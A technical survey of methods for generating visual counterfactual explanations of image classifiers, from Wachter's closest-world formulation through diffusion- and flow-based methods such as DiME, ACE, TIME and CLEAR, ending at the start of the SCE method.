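# Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers: generating them with SCE and testing whether they are valid

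## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an altered version of an image that the classifier classifies differently from the original. People use the change to see what the decision depended on. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into "blond" and "not blond". The classifier labels one photograph "blond", but labels it "not blond" when either the hair is darkened or a beard is added.

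Darker hair is the change one would hope to see, since the class is about hair colour. The beard reveals a problem, because a blond man with a beard is still blond. A classifier that changes its decision when a beard is added has learned something about men and women that it uses in place of hair colour. Blond men are rare in CelebA, the collection of face photographs on which researchers usually train such classifiers, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to that gap. A classifier can depend on both hair colour and beards, so somebody who saw only the version with darker hair could not rule out that beards also affect the decision.

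The original photograph is the *factual* and each altered version is a *counterfactual*.

### The closest possible world

The idea entered machine learning through law and philosophy. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) focuses on people who have been refused something by an automated system. In its example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused her because she earns £30,000 a year, and that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. This explanation states how the output depends on facts about the applicant, without describing the inside of the system, which may contain millions of interacting variables. Anyone with access to the system can check the explanation by entering the higher income.

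In their general definition, a system returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values; had those variables had other values, and had everything else stayed the same, it would have returned $p'$. Many such statements are true of any one decision. The ideal one changes as little as possible, and for this Wachter and colleagues borrow a notion from the philosophical literature on counterfactuals, the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. To find it, they hold the trained model $f$ fixed and vary its input:

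$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the candidate, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is a distance measure. The squared term penalizes outputs far from $y'$, and $d$ penalizes candidates far from $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term relative to $d$. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

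Most of the difficulty is in choosing $d$, as Wachter and colleagues show with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average result. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a prediction somewhat above average. With ordinary squared distance, the search barely changed the grade average and exam score but set race to 0.9, although that variable can only be 0 or 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned a grade average of −1.6. It returned a student who could exist only after they rescaled each variable by its spread in the data. That student had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

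The network and the student were the same throughout. "Nearest" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a distance measure, and a search that minimizes only distance will return inputs that don't correspond to anything real.

### The same problem for images

For images, Bender and colleagues write the standard problem like this:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')<0 \;\;\text{and}\;\; x'\in\mathcal{M}$$

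The classifier's score $f$ is a single number, positive for the factual's class (e.g. "blond") and negative for the other class. Images with a score of zero form the *decision boundary*, and the condition $f(x')<0$ means that the counterfactual must lie on the opposite side of it from the factual.

The other condition restricts the search to possible worlds. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Images like those of the dataset take up a very small part of the space of all such lists, called the *data manifold* $\mathcal{M}$. Some toy datasets have a manifold simple enough to describe completely. Bender and colleagues use one in which each image shows a square on a background. Four numbers (the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background and the square's two coordinates) determine the whole image,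 so the manifold has four dimensions however many pixels there are. Nobody can write down such coordinates for faces, so a method has to learn the manifold from examples. To do this it needs a *generator*, a model trained to produce images like those of the dataset.

The distance $d$ can be the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values, which favours a few large changes, or the sum of the squared differences, which favours many small ones. Neither sum corresponds closely to how people compare pictures. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel changes the values along every edge, but a viewer will notice nothing.

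It is also unclear whether a counterfactual should make the smallest possible change. If a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a faint combination of unrelated pixels is enough to change its classification. Bender and colleagues would prefer a larger change that clearly alters the mouth and leaves the rest alone. They call this sparsity, meaning that the change is concentrated in a few features that a person can interpret. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, still insists on closeness, because a counterfactual that is farther away than necessary can include changes that don't affect the classification. If the loan applicant's counterfactual has both a higher salary and a different gender, she will suspect that gender mattered, even if it made no difference to the model. The two positions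 seem compatible, since both object to irrelevant changes and they disagree over whether to count changes in pixels or in features.

### Why the nearest image usually explains nothing

We can use the *gradient* of $f$ at an image to choose the direction of the search. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope is the rate at which the score rises as that value increases. To lower the score, we take a small step against the gradient, recompute it at the new image, and repeat until the score is negative.

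If one does this directly in pixels, the result is nearly always useless. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, illustrate the collapse with a well-known attack on classifiers, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount $\eta$, up or down, whichever is the harmful direction. For small $\eta$ the score becomes approximately

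$$f(x') \approx f(x) - \eta \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For the small photograph above, the sum has 49,152 terms, none of them negative, so the score can fall a long way even if no single value moves by more than $\eta$. The decision can then flip while the picture looks the same. The result is an *adversarial example*, an image altered so that the decision flips although nothing meaningful in it has changed. It meets the demands for a changed decision and a small distance, but as Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, it gives the user no real feedback.

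Freiesleben explains geometrically why this happens with images in particular. The training images occupy a small part of the space, and those of different classes lie far apart. A search for the nearest point with a different classification will therefore probably end in a region where the classifier had no training examples and its output is unreliable. The deeper causes are disputed. One account that Freiesleben reports is that classifiers learn patterns that do predict the class but that people cannot see. If that is right, the invisible noise accurately shows what the classifier uses but does not explain the classification to a person.

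Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that the choice of distance determines whether a change is meaningful or adversarial. Freiesleben had left this as an empirical question. Most methods for images rely on the manifold condition instead of a better distance, now usually with a *diffusion model* as the generator.

A diffusion model has an easy half and a hard half. The easy half adds noise to a clean image $x_0$:

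$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so the image gradually gives way to noise. Removing the noise is harder. A neural network learns to undo one small step at a time, going from $x_t$ back to a slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$. Running it many times in a row turns pure noise into an image like those it learned from. A counterfactual search can add a little noise to the candidate image and then remove it again. This tends to remove faint adversarial patterns too, and the result resembles an image from the dataset.

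This protects against static, but a classifier can also have local irregularities among natural-looking images. A flip that exploits one of these irregularities is an *on-manifold adversarial example*. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), Bender and colleagues' algorithm, addresses this problem through *distillation*. It trains a second classifier, called the *surrogate*, to reproduce the outputs of the first. The search then follows the surrogate's gradients, which are smoother.

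### A changed decision and a changed class

Jeanneret and colleagues call a counterfactual valid if it changes the classifier's prediction. Oueslati and colleagues do the same and treat realism as a separate property. In this report, a valid counterfactual must change the decision robustly and stay on the data manifold. Even this stricter definition does not establish whether the image has really changed class, for example whether the person in the new picture is no longer blond.

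Freiesleben builds his definitions on this difference. A counterfactual to $x$ is the nearest input with $f(x')\neq f(x)$, whatever its correct label. An adversarial example must be near $x$, be classified differently from $x$, and also be misclassified, meaning that $f(x')$ differs from the label a competent person would give. A classifier of handwritten digits that never errs therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Given a 3, the most similar image that it classifies as a 9 is an actual 9 that looks rather like the 3. Freiesleben aims this argument at *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020), which treats the two as formally equivalent. The argument succeeds against a strict identity, but it does not help anyone who has an imperfect classifier and an image that has just changed the classifier's output.

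For that situation, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) offer a more practical distinction in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. A counterfactual is *true* if the feature that defines the class has changed, and *false* if only some other feature has. In their example, a classifier sorts microscope images of ovarian follicles into "primordial" and "growing". The arrangement of the granulosa cells around the egg cell defines the class, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Removing granulosa cells from a growing follicle turns it into a primordial one, so that counterfactual is true. Merely enlarging a primordial follicle makes the classifier label it "growing", but an expert would not, so that counterfactual is false.

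The word "false" is misleading, because the fault often lies with the classifier rather than the explanation. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs with a watermark in the corner, which was mostly bold on smiling faces and mostly faint on the others. The watermark is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is called a *Clever Hans* predictor, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender also cite a case from outside the laboratory, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital.

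The Clever Hans paper by Bender and colleagues contains a similar smile classifier, with a copyright tag as the watermark, and a measurement of how bad the reliance is. They divided the images into four groups, by smile and by tag, and averaged the accuracies of the four. The result was 51.3%. A classifier that went by the tag alone would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, which makes 50%, so this one can hardly have been using the mouth. Its counterfactuals changed the tag. They were false counterfactuals, every one, and they were also the correct explanation of this classifier, whereas a set of pictures with neatly altered mouths would have concealed the fault. (After retraining, the counterfactuals changed the facial expression.)

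By Freiesleben's definition the picture with the altered tag would count as adversarial, since it is near the original and misclassified. That puts it in one box with invisible noise, which is awkward for anyone who wants to find shortcuts: the tag is in plain view and the classifier responds to it systematically. It is better to keep the two apart. For a photograph of a smiling face with a bold watermark, the possibilities are these:

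| What changes in the picture | Classifier's decision | Real class | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smile disappears | flips | changes | true counterfactual |
| The watermark fades | flips | stays | false counterfactual |
| Invisible noise appears | flips | stays | adversarial example |
| The smile disappears | stays "smiling" | changes | failed attempt, and a hint that the classifier ignores the mouth |

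### What a heatmap leaves out

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, which gives each pixel a share of the score and displays the shares as colours over the image. Heatmaps work very well for the watermark. Those of Delzer and Bender highlight it, and in one photograph of an unsmiling person they show the mouth counting towards "not smiling" and the bold watermark counting against it. Nobody needs a counterfactual to find a fault that sits in one corner of the picture. Heatmaps also avoid a difficult search that Bender and colleagues concede every counterfactual method has to carry out.

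But a heatmap shows where the classifier responded without showing what change there would alter the decision. A bright patch over a follicle could mean that the classifier relies on the cells or on size, because both features occupy the same pixels. Heatmaps can also miss a sensitivity to rescaling or to the overall colour of an image, according to the Clever Hans paper by Bender and colleagues. They also cannot highlight the absence of a feature, such as the lack of a beard on the blond face from the beginning.

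A counterfactual can show that the beard affects the classifier's answer, but only if the image passes three tests. The decision test is whether the answer has really changed or the search has only found a quirk in this one set of trained weights. The manifold test is whether the new image is still the kind the dataset contains. If it is not, the answer may have changed because the picture is strange rather than because of the beard. The content test is whether the visible change is the one the classifier responds to. This test is the hardest to carry out because it requires independent knowledge of what the classifier relies on, and a user who already had that knowledge would seldom need the explanation.

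## Choosing a generator to keep the search among natural images

Making counterfactuals requires choosing a generator first, because a search over raw pixels nearly always ends in an adversarial example. Methods differ mainly in how they connect the generator to the classifier. That connection determines how long each counterfactual takes to generate, whether the user has to train a new model, and whether the method needs the classifier's gradients or only its predictions.

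### Searching a generator's latent space

Many generators turn a list of numbers, the *latent code* $z$, into an image $x=g(z)$. A small change to the code usually gives a slightly different natural image, so the user can search over codes instead of pixels. They find the code of the factual, change it until the classifier's decision flips, and decode the result.

*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) does this with generators that have an exact or approximate inverse. The generator with an exact inverse here is a *normalizing flow*, a network that can also run backwards, so every image has exactly one code. ("Diffeomorphic" describes a mapping that is smooth in both directions.) An earlier workshop paper, *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021), had already connected gradient steps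 in the code with gradient steps along the data manifold, and the core of that connection needs only the chain rule.

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $g$, the table of slopes that records how fast each pixel value changes with each number in the code. The gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z f(g(z)) = J^\top \nabla_x f$$

A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the code by $-\eta J^\top\nabla_x f$. Multiplying by $J$ converts a small change of code into a change of pixels, so the image moves to

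$$x' \approx x - \eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x f$$

A search in pixels would move the image by $-\eta\nabla_x f$. Searching in the decoder's code instead multiplies this step by $JJ^\top$, to first order, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. An ordinary decoder's code has far fewer numbers than its image has pixels, so it can vary the image in only a few directions, and $J^\top$ removes any part of the pixel gradient orthogonal to all of them. If the generator has learned the manifold of natural images well, these directions run along the manifold, and the removed part is the part that points away from it.

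Suppose each image is described by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a classifier gives it the score $f = 1 - 0.2a - 5b$. All natural images have $b=0$, so the manifold is the $a$-axis. The factual lies at $a=0$, $b=0$ and has a score of 1. The classifier is 25 times as sensitive to $b$ as to $a$, and training could have left it that way because $b$ never varied in the training images.

In pixel space, the nearest point with a score of zero is $1/\sqrt{0.2^2+5^2}\approx 0.2$ away. It lies at $a\approx 0.008$ and $b\approx 0.2$, so almost the whole change is in the direction that no natural image takes. On the manifold only $a$ can change, and the score reaches zero at $a=5$, which is 25 times as far. A generator that has learned this manifold is $g(z)=(z,0)$, and its Jacobian is the column $(1,0)$. This gives

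$$JJ^\top\nabla_x f = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.2\\-5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\eta=1$, each step raises $a$ by 0.2 and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the search reaches the boundary after 25 steps. A pixel search with $\eta=0.04$ would have crossed it in one step.

The direction $-JJ^\top\nabla_x f$ is also the direction of steepest descent if we measure the length of a step in the code rather than in pixels. The choice of generator therefore partly determines what "nearest" means.

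Normalizing flows need more care because their codes have as many numbers as the image has pixels. $J$ is then square, and $J^\top$ removes no direction completely. The flow must instead shrink directions off the manifold, so that a large change in the code changes the image very little in those directions. Suppose the flow shrinks $b$ by a factor $s$, so that $g(z_1,z_2)=(z_1, s z_2)$. $JJ^\top$ then multiplies the $b$ part of the gradient by $s^2$. With $s=0.01$, the search crosses the boundary at $a\approx4.7$ and $b\approx0.01$, close to the right answer. With $s=0.1$, it crosses at $a\approx0.7$ and $b\approx0.17$, and $b$ accounts for 86% of the fall in the score. So even with a fairly good model of the data, the search can still follow an adversarial direction if the classifier is sensitive enough to it.

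Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. Their gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. This is probably because an autoencoder built to reproduce fine detail can also encode adversarial patterns. $JJ^\top$ also doesn't help against irregularities of the classifier along the manifold, which is why SCE adds its surrogate.

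*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodriguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) describes DiVE, a method that searches the latent space of a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Training a VAE spreads the codes so that nearby ones decode to similar images. DiVE encodes the factual, adds a perturbation to the code and adjusts the perturbation until the classifier assigns the decoded image to the other class. It generates several counterfactuals at once and penalizes similarity between them.

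The counterfactuals can still be trivial, such as a broader smile to explain a smile classifier's decision. One variant therefore uses Fisher information to estimate how strongly the classifier responds to each latent direction, and holds the most influential directions fixed. The search then has to flip the decision by changing something else, such as hair colour. This is a good way to look for shortcuts, but the resulting explanations leave out the classifier's main reason for its decision.

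DiVE's main weakness is the quality of its images. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists results for CelebA-HQ, a version of the CelebA faces at 256 by 256 pixels. A face verification network matched only 35.7% of DiVE's smile counterfactuals to the person in the factual image. If the person has changed, the user can't tell whether the smile or something else in the face changed the classifier's prediction.

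Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, raise two further objections that apply to any latent search. With many classes, the path from one class to another can be long and pass through regions belonging to other classes, where the gradient towards the target nearly vanishes. The search also tends to stop as soon as it crosses the classifier's boundary, so a digit that the classifier now labels "6" may lack the features of a real 6.

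### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce much better pictures. In place of a latent code, they use a partly noised image, which keeps the rough structure of the factual but lets the model fill in the details. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which adds noise to the factual once and then steers the denoising. At every step, it shifts the image slightly towards the target class, while other loss terms keep the image close to the factual.

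To find that direction, DiME needs the classifier's gradient, and the classifier has learned from clean photographs. Its gradient on a noisy image is of little use. Earlier work on guided diffusion trained a special classifier on noisy images, but that would no longer be the classifier the user wants to explain. DiME instead completes the denoising at every step. From step $t$ it runs the diffusion model $t$ times to get a clean preview, evaluates the classifier on the preview, uses the gradient for a single guided step and discards the preview. A run of $T$ steps thus needs

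$$T + (T-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

denoising passes for the previews alone. For 100 steps that makes 5,050.

FastDiME, from Weng, Pegios and colleagues' *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), needs one pass per preview. A diffusion network estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in an image $x_t$ anyway, so one can put this estimate into the noising formula and solve for the clean image:

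$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The computation now grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$, but the previews are blurry while there is still a lot of noise, because many clean images fit the same noisy one and the estimate is roughly their average. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical speed-up of about 20 times. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reports a larger one on CelebA, where DiME made about 0.01 counterfactuals per second and FastDiME made 1.25, with the largest batches that fitted on one type of graphics processor. The speed-up evidently depends on the number of steps and on how many images fit into memory.

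FastDiME also uses a mask to confine its changes to part of the image. Guo, Christensen and colleagues' *MaskDiME* (2026) keeps adapting its mask during generation, guided by the classifier's gradients.

Settings that work on one dataset can fail on another. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME with its default settings had a *flip rate* of 41% on CelebA-HQ, meaning that it changed the classifier's decision for that share of the attempted images. Increasing the weight of the guidance raised the rate to 97%. Zeng and colleagues report much lower rates on three pairs of animal classes, such as sorrel horse and zebra, from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. DiME flipped none of the images, and FastDiME flipped between 14% and 20%. These figures probably understate what the methods can achieve, because researchers seldom tune a competitor's method as patiently as their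 own, and the CelebA-HQ results show how much tuning can matter. They are still low enough to justify a trial run before using either method on such images.

DVCE (Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations), published by Augustin and colleagues in 2022, also starts from a partly noised factual but steers with a different gradient. It adds a second, *adversarially robust* classifier, trained to withstand adversarial examples. Following the gradient of such a classifier tends to produce visible changes. According to Sevellec and colleagues, DVCE uses the robust classifier's gradient if it points in roughly the same direction as the explained classifier's, within a cone around it, and otherwise projects the robust gradient onto that cone.

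The user therefore needs a robust classifier trained on very similar data for a similar task. Farid and colleagues also found that this second classifier influences the counterfactuals. This is a serious fault in an explanation, because a change in the image may reflect what the second classifier responds to instead of the one being explained. On the three ImageNet pairs, DVCE's flip rate was 57.8% for horses and zebras and about 99% for the two pairs of cats.

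ACE (Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations), the method in Jeanneret and colleagues' paper on adversarial attacks, doesn't steer the denoising at all. It changes the pixels of the candidate directly but shows the classifier only a filtered version. The filter $F_\tau$ adds $\tau$ steps of noise to the candidate and removes them again. ACE then solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{class}}\bigl(F_\tau(x');\,y'\bigr) + \lambda_d\, d(x',x)$$

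where $L_{\text{class}}$ is small if the classifier assigns the filtered image to the target class $y'$, and $\lambda_d$ sets the weight of the distance. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. The derivation for latent codes carries over, with $F_\tau$ in place of $g$: each step moves the filtered image by $J_F J_F^\top$ times the classifier's gradient, apart from the pull of the distance term. A faint adversarial pattern in the candidate hardly affects the filter's output, so the gradient for it is small.

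Passing gradients through a long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of computation, so Jeanneret and colleagues kept the chain short. On CelebA they used 5 steps out of 50 and repeated the optimization 50 times. Using so few steps adds little noise, which leaves the outline of the image intact. This works well for changing smiles and ages but makes larger transformations difficult. For smiles and ages, they report that ACE flipped the classifier's decision on at least 95% of the images. Between horses and zebras, Zeng and colleagues report a flip rate for ACE of 47% when its distance is the sum of absolute differences and 81% when it uses squared differences.

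The filter also alters things unrelated to the class, such as the hairstyle when the target is the smile. ACE restores them at the end with *RePaint*, a technique for filling in missing parts of a picture. First it compares the result with the factual, widens the areas that differ and applies a threshold. This gives a mask $m$ that is 1 where the change may stay and 0 elsewhere. Then it denoises the result once more, and before each step it combines the current image $x_t$ with an equally noisy copy of the factual, $x_t^{\text{fact}}$:

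$$x'_t = m\odot x_t + (1-m)\odot x_t^{\text{fact}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The diffusion model processes the new mouth and the old background together at every noise level, so it can adjust the mouth to its surroundings, whereas pasting the background around the mouth could leave a seam. Outside the mask, the final image is identical to the factual. But ACE does this restoration after the search has ended, when the classifier no longer guides the image, so the restoration can undo some of what the search achieved. SCE therefore applies RePaint during the search.

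Restored pixels also complicate the usual measure of realism, the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A lower value is better. For smiles on CelebA, ACE scored 1.27 and DiME 3.17. Jeanneret and colleagues distrust this comparison, although it favours their own method, ACE, because most pixels in a counterfactual are copied from the same photographs that serve as the reference. When they compared counterfactuals from one half of the data with photographs from the other half, ACE still led, but by a much smaller margin, with 3.97 against 4.89 for DiME.

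### Borrowing a large pretrained generator

DiVE, DiME and ACE need a generator trained on images like those in the dataset. This training takes days, according to *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023). Training can also fail if the dataset is small. Some newer methods use a model already trained on a huge collection of images, such as Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text.

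Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, runs the diffusion in the compact latent space of an autoencoder, where each step takes less computation. It encodes the factual, adds noise and guides the denoising with one-step previews, as FastDiME does. LDCE also introduces a filter on the classifier's gradient. A generator that accepts a class name or a text can predict the noise with and without this input, and the difference between the two predictions points towards typical images of the class. LDCE divides the image into patches, measures the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient in each patch, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle exceeds a threshold.

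Farid and colleagues tested LDCE on ImageNet, CelebA-HQ and collections of flowers and pets, at 256 by 256 pixels and with four quite different classifiers. On the three ImageNet pairs, Zeng and colleagues report flip rates from 81% to 100% for LDCE. Its images of horses and zebras were less realistic than DVCE's, with an FID of 84.2 compared with 33.1. If the classifier relies on a watermark that the generator does not associate with the class, LDCE's filter may discard the gradient that would have exposed this reliance.

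TIME, the method in Jeanneret and colleagues' text-to-image paper, needs only the classifier's predictions. It teaches Stable Diffusion a few invented words. One word stands for the general look of the dataset, and TIME learns it from all the training images. Each class also has its own word, which TIME learns from the images the classifier assigned to that class. TIME learns each word by adjusting the numbers that represent it until Stable Diffusion is as good as possible at denoising the images for that word.

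To make a counterfactual, TIME first runs the generator backwards with the word for the original class, using a technique that recovers the factual exactly when one runs it forwards again. It then runs forwards with the word for the target class. Many images hardly changed at first, so Jeanneret and colleagues also pushed the generator away from the original class. If $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is the noise that the generator predicts when it receives the target word, and $\epsilon_{\text{original}}$ the noise it predicts with the original one, the estimate becomes

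$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{target}} + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\text{target}} - \epsilon_{\text{original}}\bigr)$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the push. If the decision still doesn't flip, TIME tries again with more noise or a larger $w$.

Learning the words takes hours on a modest graphics card. On CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256 pixels, Zeng and colleagues report flip rates of 97.1% for smiles and 89.9% for age, though the face verification network matched only 79.3% of the age counterfactuals to the original person. Another problem is that an invented word stands for whatever the images with one prediction have in common, whether or not the classifier uses those features. If most people whom the classifier labels "blond" are women, the word for "blond" will include feminine features even if the classifier's decision depends only on hair.

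### Methods based on flow matching

*Flow matching* trains a generator to predict a velocity instead of noise. During training, one picks a starting point $x_0$, usually noise, and an image $x_1$, and takes the point $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ on the straight line between them. The network learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To generate an image, one starts from noise at $t=0$ and follows the predicted velocity in small steps to $t=1$. Time runs in the opposite direction from the usual diffusion convention. The path involves no further randomness, and one can also follow it backwards.

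LeapFactual uses this reversibility. It encodes the factual with a VAE, then follows a flow back towards noise, giving the network the factual's predicted class as an extra input. Cao and colleagues call this step *lifting* and argue that it removes the information belonging to the class and keeps the rest, for example a person's handwriting without the identity of the digit. The method then follows the flow forwards with the target class as the input, which they call *landing*, and repeats both steps as often as the dataset requires. LeapFactual needs only labels from the classifier, so human annotators can take its place.

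Cao and colleagues tested LeapFactual on standard benchmarks and on astrophysics data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, LeapFactual needed 860,000 arithmetic operations per counterfactual by Sevellec and colleagues' count, about 200 times fewer than their own method. Of the methods compared, LeapFactual produced digits that were closest to the originals but least like real digits of the target class. Sevellec and colleagues did not try it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, because the VAE's reconstruction errors would have dominated the result.

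Zeng and colleagues' method, CLEAR, returns to the classifier's gradients and asks when they work against the generator. It mixes the factual's latent code with noise (60% code, 40% noise) and follows a pretrained flow to a clean image in 20 steps. At each step there are two directions, the flow's velocity $v$ and the change $u$ that would favour the target class. If they conflict, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ that runs directly against $v$ and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it, and weakens only the former:

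$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(1,\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

At a cosine of −0.1, which is a slight conflict, the opposing part loses a fifth of its strength, and at −0.5 or below it disappears. CLEAR also computes a mask from a heatmap of the classifier, changes only the pixels inside the mask, and copies the rest from the factual.

The tests covered smiles and age on CelebA-HQ and the three ImageNet pairs, again at 256 by 256 pixels. For smiles, CLEAR flipped 99.6% of the images with an FID of 2.18, and it ran 58 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. Much of this performance seems to come from the mask. Removing the treatment of conflicts raised the FID to 4.47, while letting the classifier evaluate the whole decoded image rather than only the masked part raised it to 9.74. Zeng and colleagues set the size of the mask by hand,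 before any widening, at 5% of the pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. A mask of this kind can miss the same things heatmaps miss, so CLEAR would be a poor choice for finding a shortcut like overall colour.

CounterFlow uses no noise. Sevellec and colleagues train a flow from images of one class to images of another, with both classes as inputs to the network. They pair each training image with a similar one from the other class, measuring similarity in the latent space of a VAE. A second term in the training objective rewards steps that move the classifier's prediction towards the target class. After training, the flow generates a counterfactual in 40 steps along the learned velocity, without further optimization.

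CounterFlow flipped 99.6% of the images on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, where FastDiME flipped 16% and used about 900 times as much computation. Higher resolutions remain untested. The counterfactuals may also reveal little about a particular classifier. Without the term for the classifier's response, CounterFlow still flipped 68.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, presumably because almost any classifier will label a frog that has been turned into a ship as a ship. When Sevellec and colleagues left out a preprocessing step, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.3%, but the flip rate stayed at 100% and the realism scores hardly changed. They conclude that the classifier need not be accurate and only has to have a decision boundary that the method can exploit. The result could also mean that the counterfactuals depend little on which classifier is being explained. They must depend on it somewhat,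 though, since the flip rate fell to 83.5% with an adversarially robust classifier.

### Matching the method to the classifier and the data

Users who can't obtain gradients can only use TIME and LeapFactual from this group. If gradients are available, they are worth using to find a shortcut, because a method that learns what the predicted classes look like can't separate the features the classifier uses from those that merely accompany them. For faces and everyday photographs, a pretrained generator saves days of training. A generator trained on pictures from the web may not have learned the manifold of microscope images or X-rays, so for these it is safer to train a diffusion model on the dataset itself, provided the dataset is large enough, and use it with ACE or FastDiME.

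The resolutions below are those of the tests described above.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Training needed | Resolution in pixels | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals | gradients | invertible generator | depends on the generator | weak suppression lets adversarial directions through |
| DiVE | gradients | VAE, days | 256 × 256 | changes the person's identity |
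| DiME | gradients | diffusion model, days | 128 × 128 to 256 × 256 | very slow; sensitive to settings |
| FastDiME | gradients | diffusion model | 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 | low flip rates outside faces |
| DVCE | gradients | diffusion model and robust classifier | 256 × 256 | robust classifier influences the result |
| ACE | gradients | diffusion model, days | 128 × 128 to 256 × 256 | slow; struggles with large changes |
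| LDCE | gradients | none with a suitable pretrained model | 256 × 256 | poorer realism; may filter out a shortcut |
| TIME | predictions | a few invented words, hours | 256 × 256 | adds features that only accompany the class |
| LeapFactual | predictions | flow, and a VAE if none exists | 28 × 28 (MNIST) | limited by the VAE's reconstructions |
| CLEAR | gradients | none with a suitable pretrained flow | 256 × 256 | cannot show changes outside its mask |
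| CounterFlow | gradients in training, then predictions | new flow for each classifier | 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 | may depend little on the classifier |

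## Generating counterfactuals with SCE, step by step

SCE takes a trained classifier $f$, a diffusion model of the data and a factual, and returns one or more counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues took much of the method from ACE. Their main additions are the smoother surrogate and a "lock", which keeps each new counterfactual from repeating the change made in an earlier one.

### The aims behind the design

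Bender and colleagues start from a list of criteria that Swartout and Moore drew up in 1993 for explanations in expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by specialists. The criteria are fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, little added work in building the system, and efficiency at run time.

*Fidelity* means that the explanation describes what the system does. Bender and colleagues infer from this that a counterfactual's change must be plausible in practice and that the classifier must respond strongly to it. Earlier methods used a generator to make the change plausible, but most had no protection against local irregularities in the classifier. *Understandability* means that a person can take in the explanation quickly, so only a few features of the image should change. *Sufficiency* means that the explanation contains enough information to act on. One counterfactual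 is seldom enough because a classifier can depend on several features, so SCE tries to produce several counterfactuals that change different features.

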